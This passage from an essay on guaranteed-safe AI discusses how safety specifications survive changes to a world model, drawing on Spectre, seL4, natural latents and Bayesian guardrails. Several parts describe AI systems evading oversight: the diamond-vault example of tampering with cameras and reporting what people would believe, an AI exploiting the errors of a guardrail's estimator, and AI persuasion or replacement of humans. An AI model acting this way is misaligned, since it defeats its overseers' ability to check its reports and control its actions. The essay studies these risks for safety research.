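Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, gave the general idea a mathematical form. A contract C assigns to each run of a program a sequence of observations, written in the vocabulary of the instruction set. Let H(s) be what an attacker can observe on the actual hardware. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program,

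C(s) = C(s′) implies H(s) = H(s′).

The programmer must prove that C(s) = C(s′) whenever s ~ s′. Together, the two statements imply that H(s) = H(s′) whenever s ~ s′, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret. The programmer's proof does not have to mention a cache. If a manufacturer redesigns the cache and shows that the new chip satisfies the same contract, the proof still applies.

Guarnieri and colleagues compared several contracts using simplified models of processors. Three of them show how the responsibility can shift:

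| What an attacker may learn | Processors that satisfy the contract | What programmers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses on the path the program really takes | Simple ones without speculation | Follow the old constant-time rules |
| The same, and also on mispredicted paths | Speculative ones, with or without the new protections | Check mispredicted paths too |
| Branches, addresses and loaded values on the real path, but no data loaded only on a mispredicted path | Speculative ones with the new protections | Add bounds checks to confine an untrusted program |

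Programmers had assumed the contract in the top row without writing it down. Even the proposed protections did not restore it. Some block only data that the processor loads on a mispredicted path, so a key the program has already loaded legitimately can still leak. These protections are enough to confine an untrusted program but not to protect a key inside a trusted one. The term "secure hardware" had covered both aims, and engineers now had to specify which one they meant.

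Contracts are still mostly a research topic. Reineke reports that researchers have proved that several small processors with open designs satisfy contracts, but that the methods don't scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are also secret. Outsiders can only test the commercial processors, and tests have uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD chips. ARM and Intel now promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, but these promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. How to express the promises precisely as contracts is an open question. Programs can derive a contract from a processor's design, but the most precise method still needs people to suggest which kinds of leak to look for.

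More than eight years after the disclosure, researchers have a good definition but can't show that an ordinary laptop satisfies it. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) warns that many more generations of hardware could be slowed by layers of repairs and still be vulnerable to new variants.

### What seL4's proofs covered

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. It was the first operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. Its developers have proved that the code does what its specification requires and that it enforces integrity (programs can't change data they have no right to change) and confidentiality (they can't learn it).

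seL4's published list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant channel through which information can flow, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The secrecy proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model, which include storage inside the kernel but not timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that timing was left out because the verification had no concept of time. The proofs of correctness and integrity don't need the assumption about channels. That fits what Kocher and colleagues found, since Spectre lets an attacker read memory but not change it.

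So Spectre didn't refute any of seL4's theorems. The developers had left fine-grained timing out of the secrecy proof years earlier and had said so. A guaranteed-safe AI project should be as open about the limits of its proofs. But stating the limit didn't close the timing channel, and someone who knew only that seL4 had a proof of confidentiality would have expected more protection than the proof could give.

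The developers responded by extending both the kernel and the specification. In lecture slides from July 2018, Heiser (2018) proposed "time protection" as a counterpart to memory protection, and Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, described a working version in seL4. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the system must either give each program its own share of every piece of hidden state or reset that state before the next program runs. The kernel must also wait until a fixed time before it switches, because how long the reset takes could itself reveal information.

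When the team tested this on x86 and Arm processors, it reduced the leaks. But the chips had no instruction for resetting some of the hidden state, so the team couldn't close certain channels. One workaround was to load other data into a cache to push out the old contents. The researchers couldn't verify this without an accurate model of how each cache decides what to discard, which manufacturers would be reluctant to provide.

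They therefore wrote down what they needed from the hardware and set out to prove time protection for any chip that provides it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing secrecy proofs. The group and colleagues at ETH Zürich now have a prototype processor with the missing features, based on the open RISC-V instruction set. In 2026 Sison said that integrating time protection into the kernel's proofs was still under way.

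### Rowhammer: when the old model is simply wrong

Spectre left the official results of a computation intact, but some physical effects can change them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and cite a 2019 review of Rowhammer by Onur Mutlu and Jeremie Kim. In Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, and electrical interference can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, as *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes. The flips can corrupt program code or the parameters of an AI model.

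In the instruction-set model, a memory cell keeps its value until an instruction or a device writes to it. Rowhammer changes a cell without a write to it, so the model is no longer a sound abstraction of the hardware. Proofs of correctness and integrity can then fail, as well as proofs of secrecy. The seL4 developers say their predictions don't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory.

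However, the specification "This program must not change that program's data" means the same after the discovery of Rowhammer as it did before, and a flipped bit clearly violates it. Engineers have to either correct the model's description of memory, as with the slow tractor at Smith's junction, or build memory that matches the existing description.

### Would a specification about harm fare as well?

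After Spectre, researchers found a definition that captures what they had wanted all along, so in that respect the revision went fairly well. They had several advantages that people revising a specification about harm might not have.

After the discovery of speculative leaks, researchers could still recognise the secret in the new model. Each detailed state consists of an official state plus hidden state, so a key is the same string of bytes in both models and didn't need to be redefined. A model of the world that replaced people with patterns of brain activity, or with learned quantities that nobody can interpret, would have no such match for "person". Spectre is therefore good evidence about refining a model but provides little evidence about replacing one, which is where the ontological crisis is most serious.

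Researchers also had a fairly stable informal aim, that an attacker should not learn the secret, and could test a definition against it. If code satisfies the definition and somebody still recovers the key, the definition or the hardware model must be inadequate. Some harms allow a similar test. If a certified system breaks someone's leg, its designers have missed something. But Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Further observations of the crash would not settle the dispute over whether Bob's car harmed him. Even with an aim as clear as secrecy, experts produced two definitions that classify some programs differently, and one major project chose a weaker guarantee.

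The form of the definition also helped, because "two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same" makes sense in any model once someone has specified the runs and the observations. The causal definition of harm can be reused too, but its default, its alternative actions and its utilities depend on judgements about people's interests, and people may have to reconsider all three when the model becomes more detailed.

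It was also practical for Cauligi and colleagues to assume the worst about every predictor, because programmers can often rewrite code so that it leaks no secrets, whatever the predictor guesses, although the code then runs more slowly. By contrast, a specification that treats every unclear effect on a person as harm could forbid a medical AI from recommending any option, including no treatment.

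Finally, computer engineers can change the hardware to make their model true. If a processor has no instruction to reset its cache, they can design one that does. This may also work for parts of guaranteed-safe AI, such as chips, sealed laboratories or a fenced-off warehouse, but not for the people a safety specification is meant to protect, because nobody should redesign people to fit an old definition of harm.

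I think the case supports limited optimism. When the new model keeps the old objects and people agree on a rule's purpose, they can usually restate the rule, and they do better if the purpose was recorded along with the formula. But the people who restated the constant-time rule had nearly two years, and those who rely on commercial chips are still waiting for the matching proof about the hardware. An AI system that revised its world model every week would not give people that much time.

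## Can a specification be anchored in physics or in human concepts?

A specification would take less time to repair after a change to the world model if its terms kept their meaning. Terms from physics might keep theirs, because physics changes slowly and every other description of the world has to be compatible with it. Some everyday concepts, such as "tree", might too, because they seem to turn up in any good model of the same surroundings.

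### Writing the rule in terms of molecules

David Dalrymple argued in 2023 for anchoring specifications in physics. He proposed that AI systems of about human ability should help people formalise scientific models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics. They would also formalise the bridging relations between levels of description, which state what a term at one level amounts to at the level below. People could then write a specification in high-level language in which every word had an explicit physical meaning. Dalrymple expected physical phenomena to stay the same even if powerful AI changed the world dramatically, and scientific explanations of them to be compact enough for people to understand.

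The carbon dioxide rule from the office building shows how this could work. Let P be the set of physical states of the building, each of which gives the position of every molecule. A bridge b assigns the value 1 to a physical state x if x breaks the rule. For example, b(x) might be 1 if more than 1,000 in every million molecules within half a metre of somebody's face are carbon dioxide. Each world model, old or new, comes with a map a from physical states to the model states that describe them. The set of forbidden states in the model is then

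F = { a(x) : x ∈ P and b(x) = 1 }.

In words, the rule forbids any model state that could describe a building with bad air at somebody's face. When engineers revise the model, they supply a new map a and the formula gives them the new specification, so they don't have to translate anything from the old model.

This would have exposed the mistake about the divided room. In the well-mixed model, "900 ppm" could describe a room with 1,500 ppm in the half where everybody sits, so the formula forbids that state. To allow it, the engineers would have to prove that the air mixes well enough to rule out such rooms, and in this building they would fail. The infection model has no variable for carbon dioxide, so any of its states could describe a stuffy room, and the formula forbids them all until the engineers put carbon dioxide back.

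Taken literally, the formula is far too strict. All the carbon dioxide in a room could drift towards one person by chance, so engineers would have to replace "could" with a bound on probability. They also can't check the physical states one by one, because a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues call the computational complexity immense and suggest building models in modules, the way scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Engineers could then prove that each level is a sound abstraction of the one below and run the verifier only on the top level. Dalrymple has called the framework for composing models this way the hard part of his plan.

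Dalrymple and colleagues argue that physics can serve as an anchor because our best theories are probably completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears to make no difference to present AI systems. New physics is the standard cause of an ontological crisis in the Friendly AI literature, so they would have the specification require that the system never move outside the domains where current theories are known to be accurate. Engineers could probably state this requirement in familiar terms such as energy and density, without knowing what the new physics will be. Any later theory has to reproduce the old results inside those domains, so a mapping from "carbon dioxide" to molecules should still hold.

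The hardware vulnerabilities Spectre and Rowhammer support this answer, since neither involved new physics. Engineers who had tried to prove that the instruction-set model was a sound abstraction of a real memory chip would have discovered Rowhammer, because the interference between rows of cells follows from ordinary electronics.

### Who chooses the bridge?

Carbon dioxide is an easy case because it is a single kind of molecule. A fall, a poison and an emptied bank account can all harm a person, but the physical states involved have little in common. Pärnpuu made the same point about pain. A bridge for "nobody is harmed" might therefore have to be an endless list.

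For a prohibition, the list doesn't have to be exact. As long as b marks every harmful state, it can also mark some harmless ones, because false alarms make the system less useful but not less safe. Dalrymple also wanted to specify much less than "no harm". He wanted to rule out catastrophes and perhaps add a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. Physical terms suit these goals well, since clean water is mostly defined by concentrations of contaminants, and people die outside a fairly narrow range of temperature and oxygen, whatever else they care about.

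But some catastrophes have no obvious physical signature. A commenter on Dalrymple's proposal suggested that AI systems could use persuasion to make everyone effectively insane, and argued that distinguishing this from legitimate argument might require a complete theory of human values or of good reasoning. Dalrymple replied that the AI in his design would argue only about whether a plan meets the specification. The world model would also leave human behaviour largely open, so the system couldn't work out in detail how to influence people. These restrictions make the danger less likely, but they don't provide a physical definition of insanity.

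Another commenter imagined self-replicating machines that take the world apart, record how everything was, and use the recordings in a complicated calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of the calculation, which might be running the minds of everyone who had been alive. A complete physical description would not settle its moral worth. A temporary rule could forbid the scenario and leave the question for later, but a permanent rule would require an answer.

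So somebody has to choose the bridge between human concepts and physical mechanisms, and that choice is harder to check than in physics. If temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules, the known gas laws follow from mechanics, and experiments confirm them. No measurement could confirm a bridge from molecules to harm in the same way. Yudkowsky's default for rescuing a utility function, which is to value whatever the old object turns out to consist of, doesn't help when there are several candidates. Dalrymple conceded much of this, writing that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify and that the difficulty is concentrated in the bridge. His proposal lets people make the choice once, where critics can inspect it, rather than every time the model changes.

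The proposal also has an easily missed drawback, because a specification anchored in physics fails silently when the bridge itself is wrong. A bridge defined on all physical states has a value in every situation, including those nobody considered when writing it. If the engineers had used the average over the whole room in b, the divided room would have satisfied the formula, and no later revision would have produced an error message.

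### Learning a concept from examples

If people can't write the bridge, they might train a neural network to supply it. This learned predicate is a function h that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. Developers might train it on 10,000 recorded scenes that people have labelled "harmed" or "not harmed".

These labels are attached to the scenes, so they remain usable after the model is revised. The developers can describe the same scenes in the new vocabulary and train a new predicate, h′, which is an advantage over a handwritten formula. The old and new predicates should agree about the recorded scenes, but they may disagree about other situations, and a verifier mostly has to evaluate unrecorded ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out a similar gap in attempts to learn a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, where most kinds of data don't determine the function even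 in unlimited quantities.

It is also unclear what the labels are about. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that human values are mostly about latent variables, meaning quantities that people infer from what they observe. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is happy but never find out. People want such things to be true, not just to seem true.

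A system that learns from people's judgements may learn only how things seem to them. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, but they miss massacres that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people prefer unreported massacres to reported ones.

To aim at the truth instead, the AI has to know what the latent variable refers to, and the variable may not refer to anything. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make wrong predictions if it uses that person's model of the world, but a better model contains no ghosts. This ontological crisis comes from a conflict between the person's model and the AI's, whereas de Blanc's came from a conflict between an agent's new model and its earlier one.

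Wentworth thought that some concepts are unlike "ghost". "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

A commenter on the post agreed about the problem but thought it was a mistake to look for a general rule for matching the variables of two models. People revise their ontologies all the time and have opinions about how to do it well, so the commenter thought an AI should learn and follow those opinions. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that what mattered was respect for the dead. This seems right about what people would want, but it is of little use to a verifier so far because nobody has written such opinions down in a form that a program could check.

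### The diamond in the vault

The better model may belong to a machine, in a form nobody can read. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the network must somehow take the tampering into account. So people would like to train a second component, called a reporter, to use what the network has computed to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?"

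They can train the reporter on simple scenes where they know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those scenes. A direct translator finds the diamond in the network's model and reports where it is. For example, if the model has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when people most need the truth.

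Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and found a possible counterexample to each. One remedy is to use AI to improve people's own model of the world until it is as good as the network's. But the model that predicts best might have no variables for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. They called this an ontology mismatch. People who adopted such a model would no longer know how to label the scenes.

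Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that translating the network's model into human concepts should take a shorter program than simulating a person. However, the simulation stays the same length however large the network's model becomes, while the translation may get longer with every layer between the two vocabularies, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields. The physics proposal may have the same problem, since a more fundamental vocabulary needs a longer translation to reach anything that people care about.

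Christiano and colleagues thought that a mismatch between levels of physics was a useful example but not very likely in practice. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which some of a network's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than ours and have no short explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report, and its summary describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues said that matching two models of a simple, probabilistic kind might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

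Guaranteed-safe AI avoids much of this problem if experts can read the world model, because they can look up which variable stands for the diamond. Developers still face the whole problem if they use a learned simulator as the world model or let a learning system rewrite the model.

### A concept that another model must contain

Wentworth then looked for concepts that are certain to carry over from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

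Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the left and right sides of the same car, and that Alice's variable is the car's colour, which is red or blue. Apart from the colour, nothing in one photograph gives any clue to the other. Her variable then meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the colour, the left photograph provides no further information about the right one. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
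- **Redundancy:** either photograph is enough to determine the colour. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob explains the photographs by the batch of paint that the factory used, and doesn't think in terms of colours. His variable has to meet only the mediation condition, but the theorem implies that the colour is still a function of the batch.

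To see why, suppose that one batch contained both red and blue cars. Someone who knew that a car came from this batch, and then saw that its left side was red, would learn that its right side was red too. The left photograph would still provide information about the right one, violating the mediation condition. Every batch must therefore have a single colour, which Alice can find by looking at the batch's photographs.

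Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use the left photograph itself as his variable, because someone who knows the left photograph can't learn anything more about the right one by looking at it again. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of the left photograph. By the same argument, it must also be a function of the right photograph, so it has to meet the redundancy condition.

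If a term in a safety specification is a natural latent, it should survive many revisions. Any new model that makes the same predictions about the two parts of the world, and fully explains how they are connected, contains a variable from which engineers can compute the old term. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions for a natural latent to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc's method can't do this because it requires both models from the start.

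Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. The errors are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation holds to within ε_med bits and redundancy to within ε_red bits for each part, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, which side came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually reveals it, leaving an average uncertainty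 of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

The translation's error is small on average but very uneven. Most of the 0.058 bits comes from the 6% of possible coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. If the coin is exactly fair, the uncertainty is about one full bit, and the second batch does not help. A translation with a small average error can therefore be useless near a boundary, and an AI system that saves money by staying just inside a limit will spend much of its time there.

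### When the conditions fail

Wentworth and Lorell's paper gives the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as one example of a natural latent. Any fair-sized portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, portions far enough apart are nearly independent. The carbon dioxide concentration of a well-mixed room is the same sort of variable. In the divided room, though, the southern half stays at 300 ppm however many people sit in the northern half, so a sample from the south provides no information about the air they breathe. "The room's concentration" is therefore not redundant there, so it is not a natural latent.

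The theorem gives the engineers no guarantee here, because it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. The old model predicted that the two halves would match, and the new model predicts that they won't. People often revise a model because some of its predictions were wrong, so the theorem probably won't cover the terms that caused the trouble. It can still cover other terms, because it only requires agreement about two parts of the world. A new model of airflow, for example, may leave every prediction about people's bodies unchanged.

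The conditions also suggest a test that engineers could run before putting a term into a specification. Two sensors at opposite ends of the office would have shown that "the room's concentration" was a risky term.

Some things people care about may never meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. A broken leg probably meets the conditions, because a doctor can detect it on Monday or on Tuesday. A minute of severe pain that leaves no trace is detectable only during that minute. Bob could leave it out of his latent variables and still explain every connection between that minute and the rest of the world. His model might include the pain, but Alice has no guarantee that it does.

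### Do neural networks converge on the same concepts?

How often different learners end up with the same concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do, and cite babies' ability to learn new words from a handful of examples. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known claim about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that networks with different training data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of the proposed reasons: training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one.

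Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision network turned each picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to each network and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Some later work supports the hypothesis. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) translated one model's representations of text into another's without learning from any matched pairs. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applied a similar idea to brain scans, using rotations to translate between the scans of people who had looked at different pictures.

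The original evidence was weaker than it looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher by chance, because their representations have more dimensions and researchers can search more layers for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how similar the networks still looked. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and a common measure of the overall pattern of similarities from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

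*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of links and compared the links. The results were almost the same as for neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Requiring the distances to match as well removed most of the agreement. Less than 6% of the original score was left at a setting where a 1% mismatch cuts a link's weight by about 63%. The researchers acknowledge that such a harsh penalty inevitably lowers the score. The more significant result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank.

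Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more items. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of networks that both work on images, or both on text, continued to agree. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between agreement and capability levels off for recent language models.

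Broad categories are not enough for most safety rules. Two networks may both distinguish injuries from sunsets, yet only one may classify a bruise as an injury.

Comparing several networks is also a doubtful way to check a learned predicate. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after that. They used the type of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and their own control experiment shows the problem, since networks with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Even if the scores are too high overall, it is worrying that pairs of models were more alike on problems that both got wrong (0.959) than on problems that both got right (0.897).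 Mathematics was an exception to the general trend, with models more alike on the easy problems.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation is about. Suppose every network has an internal state that occurs both when someone is injured and when someone convincingly pretends to be. The networks would match perfectly, yet none would have a state for injury alone. The human simulator in the vault has the same fault, which a comparison with other human simulators wouldn't reveal.

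Most of the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. On the present evidence, someone writing a specification can expect a new network to have a concept close to "car" or "person", but can't safely assume that it will have the same borderline cases.

### Electrons and values

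The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds will use roughly the same concepts to describe the same world. Yudkowsky mostly rejects it, and has called the thoughts of AI systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth described what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). The AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it valued "humans", it would value its own version of them and might replace us with something that matched that version but needed fewer resources. Wentworth considered such a failure of translation unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

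Yudkowsky replied with a narrower claim. He wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron in an AI's ontology, because it is used to predict nature. He expected larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky regarded both human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

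He added that developers might be unable to make an AI pursue a concept even if a good translation existed, and he guessed that this explained more of the disagreement. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he didn't expect ordinary training to make an AI pursue a concept either. He hoped other techniques would work, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a new target.

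Yudkowsky's distinction is useful for specifications whether or not he is right about the danger. A limit on a toxic gas or on the force of an impact uses concepts of the same kind as "electron". Physics and the theory of natural latents both give some reason to expect such concepts to survive revisions of the world model. "Harm" and "consent" are closer to the reflective end of his distinction.

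Another commenter thought that even reflective human concepts would appear in a good enough model. People's behaviour depends on what they value, so a system that predicts people well should have variables for their values. It should also have variables for what people say they value, since people use these descriptions to understand themselves. This is plausible, and a specification could then refer to these variables. But what people choose, what they say they want and what they would want after more thought often differ, so whoever writes the specification would still have to decide which variables it should refer to.

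## Can uncertainty about the model cover models nobody has written yet?

Engineers who are unsure which world model is right can have the verifier check an AI system against many models at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give this reply to critics who think the world is too complicated to model accurately. Their definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, so the guarantee can account for how reliable the modelling is. A broad enough collection might already contain the model that engineers will adopt next year, and the old proof would then cover it.

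### An allowance for each step

The simplest version is the allowance for errors mentioned earlier. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, the guarantee is 0.970 for 30 steps but only 0.368 for 1,000. Keeping it at 0.99 for 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

This multiplication is valid only if ε bounds the risk of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the overall error rate at each step, they have to add the risks instead, which for 1,000 steps gives a bound of 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0.

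Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewing its permission to act. This keeps n small, but it helps in the long run only if people find the model's errors between periods. Otherwise, 33 periods of 30 steps bring the figure back down to 0.37.

The value of ε is also hard to know. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in a thousand, and an AI system considers a thousand plans. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the model wrongly approves at least one of them. If dangerous shortcuts save money, a system that minimizes spending will tend to choose a wrongly approved plan. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may therefore be far lower than the error rate among the plans a capable system selects.

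### Leaving people unpredictable

The pump's range of failure rates is an example of a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when nobody can justify choosing just one. The proof has to hold for every distribution in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar treatment for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. Instead, the world model can list what each person might do without assigning probabilities, an approach computer scientists call nondeterminism. The proof must then hold for every combination of the listed behaviours.

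Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs one second to stop, during which it rolls half a metre. In the model, a worker can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot starts braking as soon as a worker is 2.5 metres away, no worker can reach it while it is still moving.

This proof doesn't depend on why workers move, whether they are distracted, in a hurry or testing the brakes. A new psychological theory would affect the proof only if it implied that people can run faster than the proof assumes. In this sense, the guarantee covers models nobody has written. The model that lets an attacker control every guess a processor makes has the same benefit.

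But every behaviour in the set is a change of position, because the model represents only positions. If a worker's scarf catches on the robot's shelf, the worker may be hurt after the robot has stopped exactly as the proof requires. Nondeterminism covers unknown causes of the outcomes in the model, but it can't add an outcome the model can't describe.

The safety margin also means that the robot never moves in a busy aisle where somebody is always within 2.5 metres. Engineers can get it moving by assuming that workers rarely run at robots, but a later model might contradict that assumption.

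### A committee of theories

Engineers who have some evidence about which theories are right can give each one a weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied how to turn these weights into a bound on the probability of harm. They assume that one of the theories is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions can underestimate the danger, because the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. Always using the theory that predicts the most harm never underestimates the danger, but a single overly pessimistic theory can then block every action. They therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data.

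Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i), which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as observations Z arrive. Rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set K if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory, H the event that harm occurs, and x the situation together with the proposed action. If α is smaller than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

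P(H | i*, Z, x) ≤ max P(H | i, Z, x) over all i in K,

at every time and for every x. A guardrail, which is a program that blocks dangerous actions, can therefore reject any action for which the right-hand side is above a chosen limit.

The bound holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, even if unlucky observations make it look worse than its rivals. Since α is smaller than this product, the true theory stays in K, and the maximum over K can't be lower than the true theory's prediction. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and engineers accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, α has to be below 0.0005.

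The result assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior probability above zero. It allows observations to depend on one another and on the AI system's actions. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the paper has a simpler result in which the guardrail needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. That bound holds only after enough data have arrived, and the paper doesn't say how much that is. Both results also assume exact posteriors. In practice a neural network would estimate them, and the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

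The theories can differ in almost everything, but H appears in all of them, so each must assign a probability to harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave producing data about harm to future work, and they expect the theories to include different interpretations of "harm".

This works well for ambiguities that people have noticed. In the divided office, "the room's concentration" could mean the average in one theory and the maximum in another, and a guardrail that kept both would apply the stricter reading. The paper discusses a similar pair, where H means "harm has occurred" in one theory and "harm has been recorded" in the other. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change and a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If the records become wrong, the data start to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one.

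### A theory with no harm in it

Suppose an AI system proposes a new drug dose, and three theories of the dose's effects have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. In the first theory, the chance of harm is 0.001. In the second, which includes an interaction with another drug, the chance is 0.02. The third is a neural network that predicts laboratory results well, but nobody can interpret its internal states or say which of them count as harm to a patient.

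If the guardrail counts "undefined" as safe, the average chance of harm is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.0027.

If the guardrail counts "undefined" as harmful, the last term becomes 0.01 × 1 and the total is 0.0127. With a limit of 0.01, the guardrail then blocks the dose, which it would approve if "undefined" counted as safe. Leaving out the third theory and rescaling the other two weights also gives 0.0027, so in practice this treats the unknown as safe.

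If "undefined" counts as harmful, the third theory uses up the whole limit by itself, so the guardrail blocks every dose with any chance of harm in the other two theories, however small. Under the rule based on K, the bound is 0.02 if K contains only the first two theories and 1 if it also contains the third. A limit of one in a million, as for a modern bridge, would require people to give all theories without a definition of harm a combined weight below one in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that none of those theories is true.

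The third theory exists and makes predictions, so data can change its weight, and researchers might one day learn to interpret it. But "some theory nobody has thought of" makes no predictions, so data can't change whatever weight people gave it.

Probabilities can also be undefined because of division by zero. The probability of harm given a scenario is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the scenario, so it is undefined if the scenario has probability zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore suggests that a guardrail could reject questions whose premise is too improbable. That is sensible, but it means the guardrail gives no estimate for the situations its theories are least equipped to handle.

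### What if none of the theories is true?

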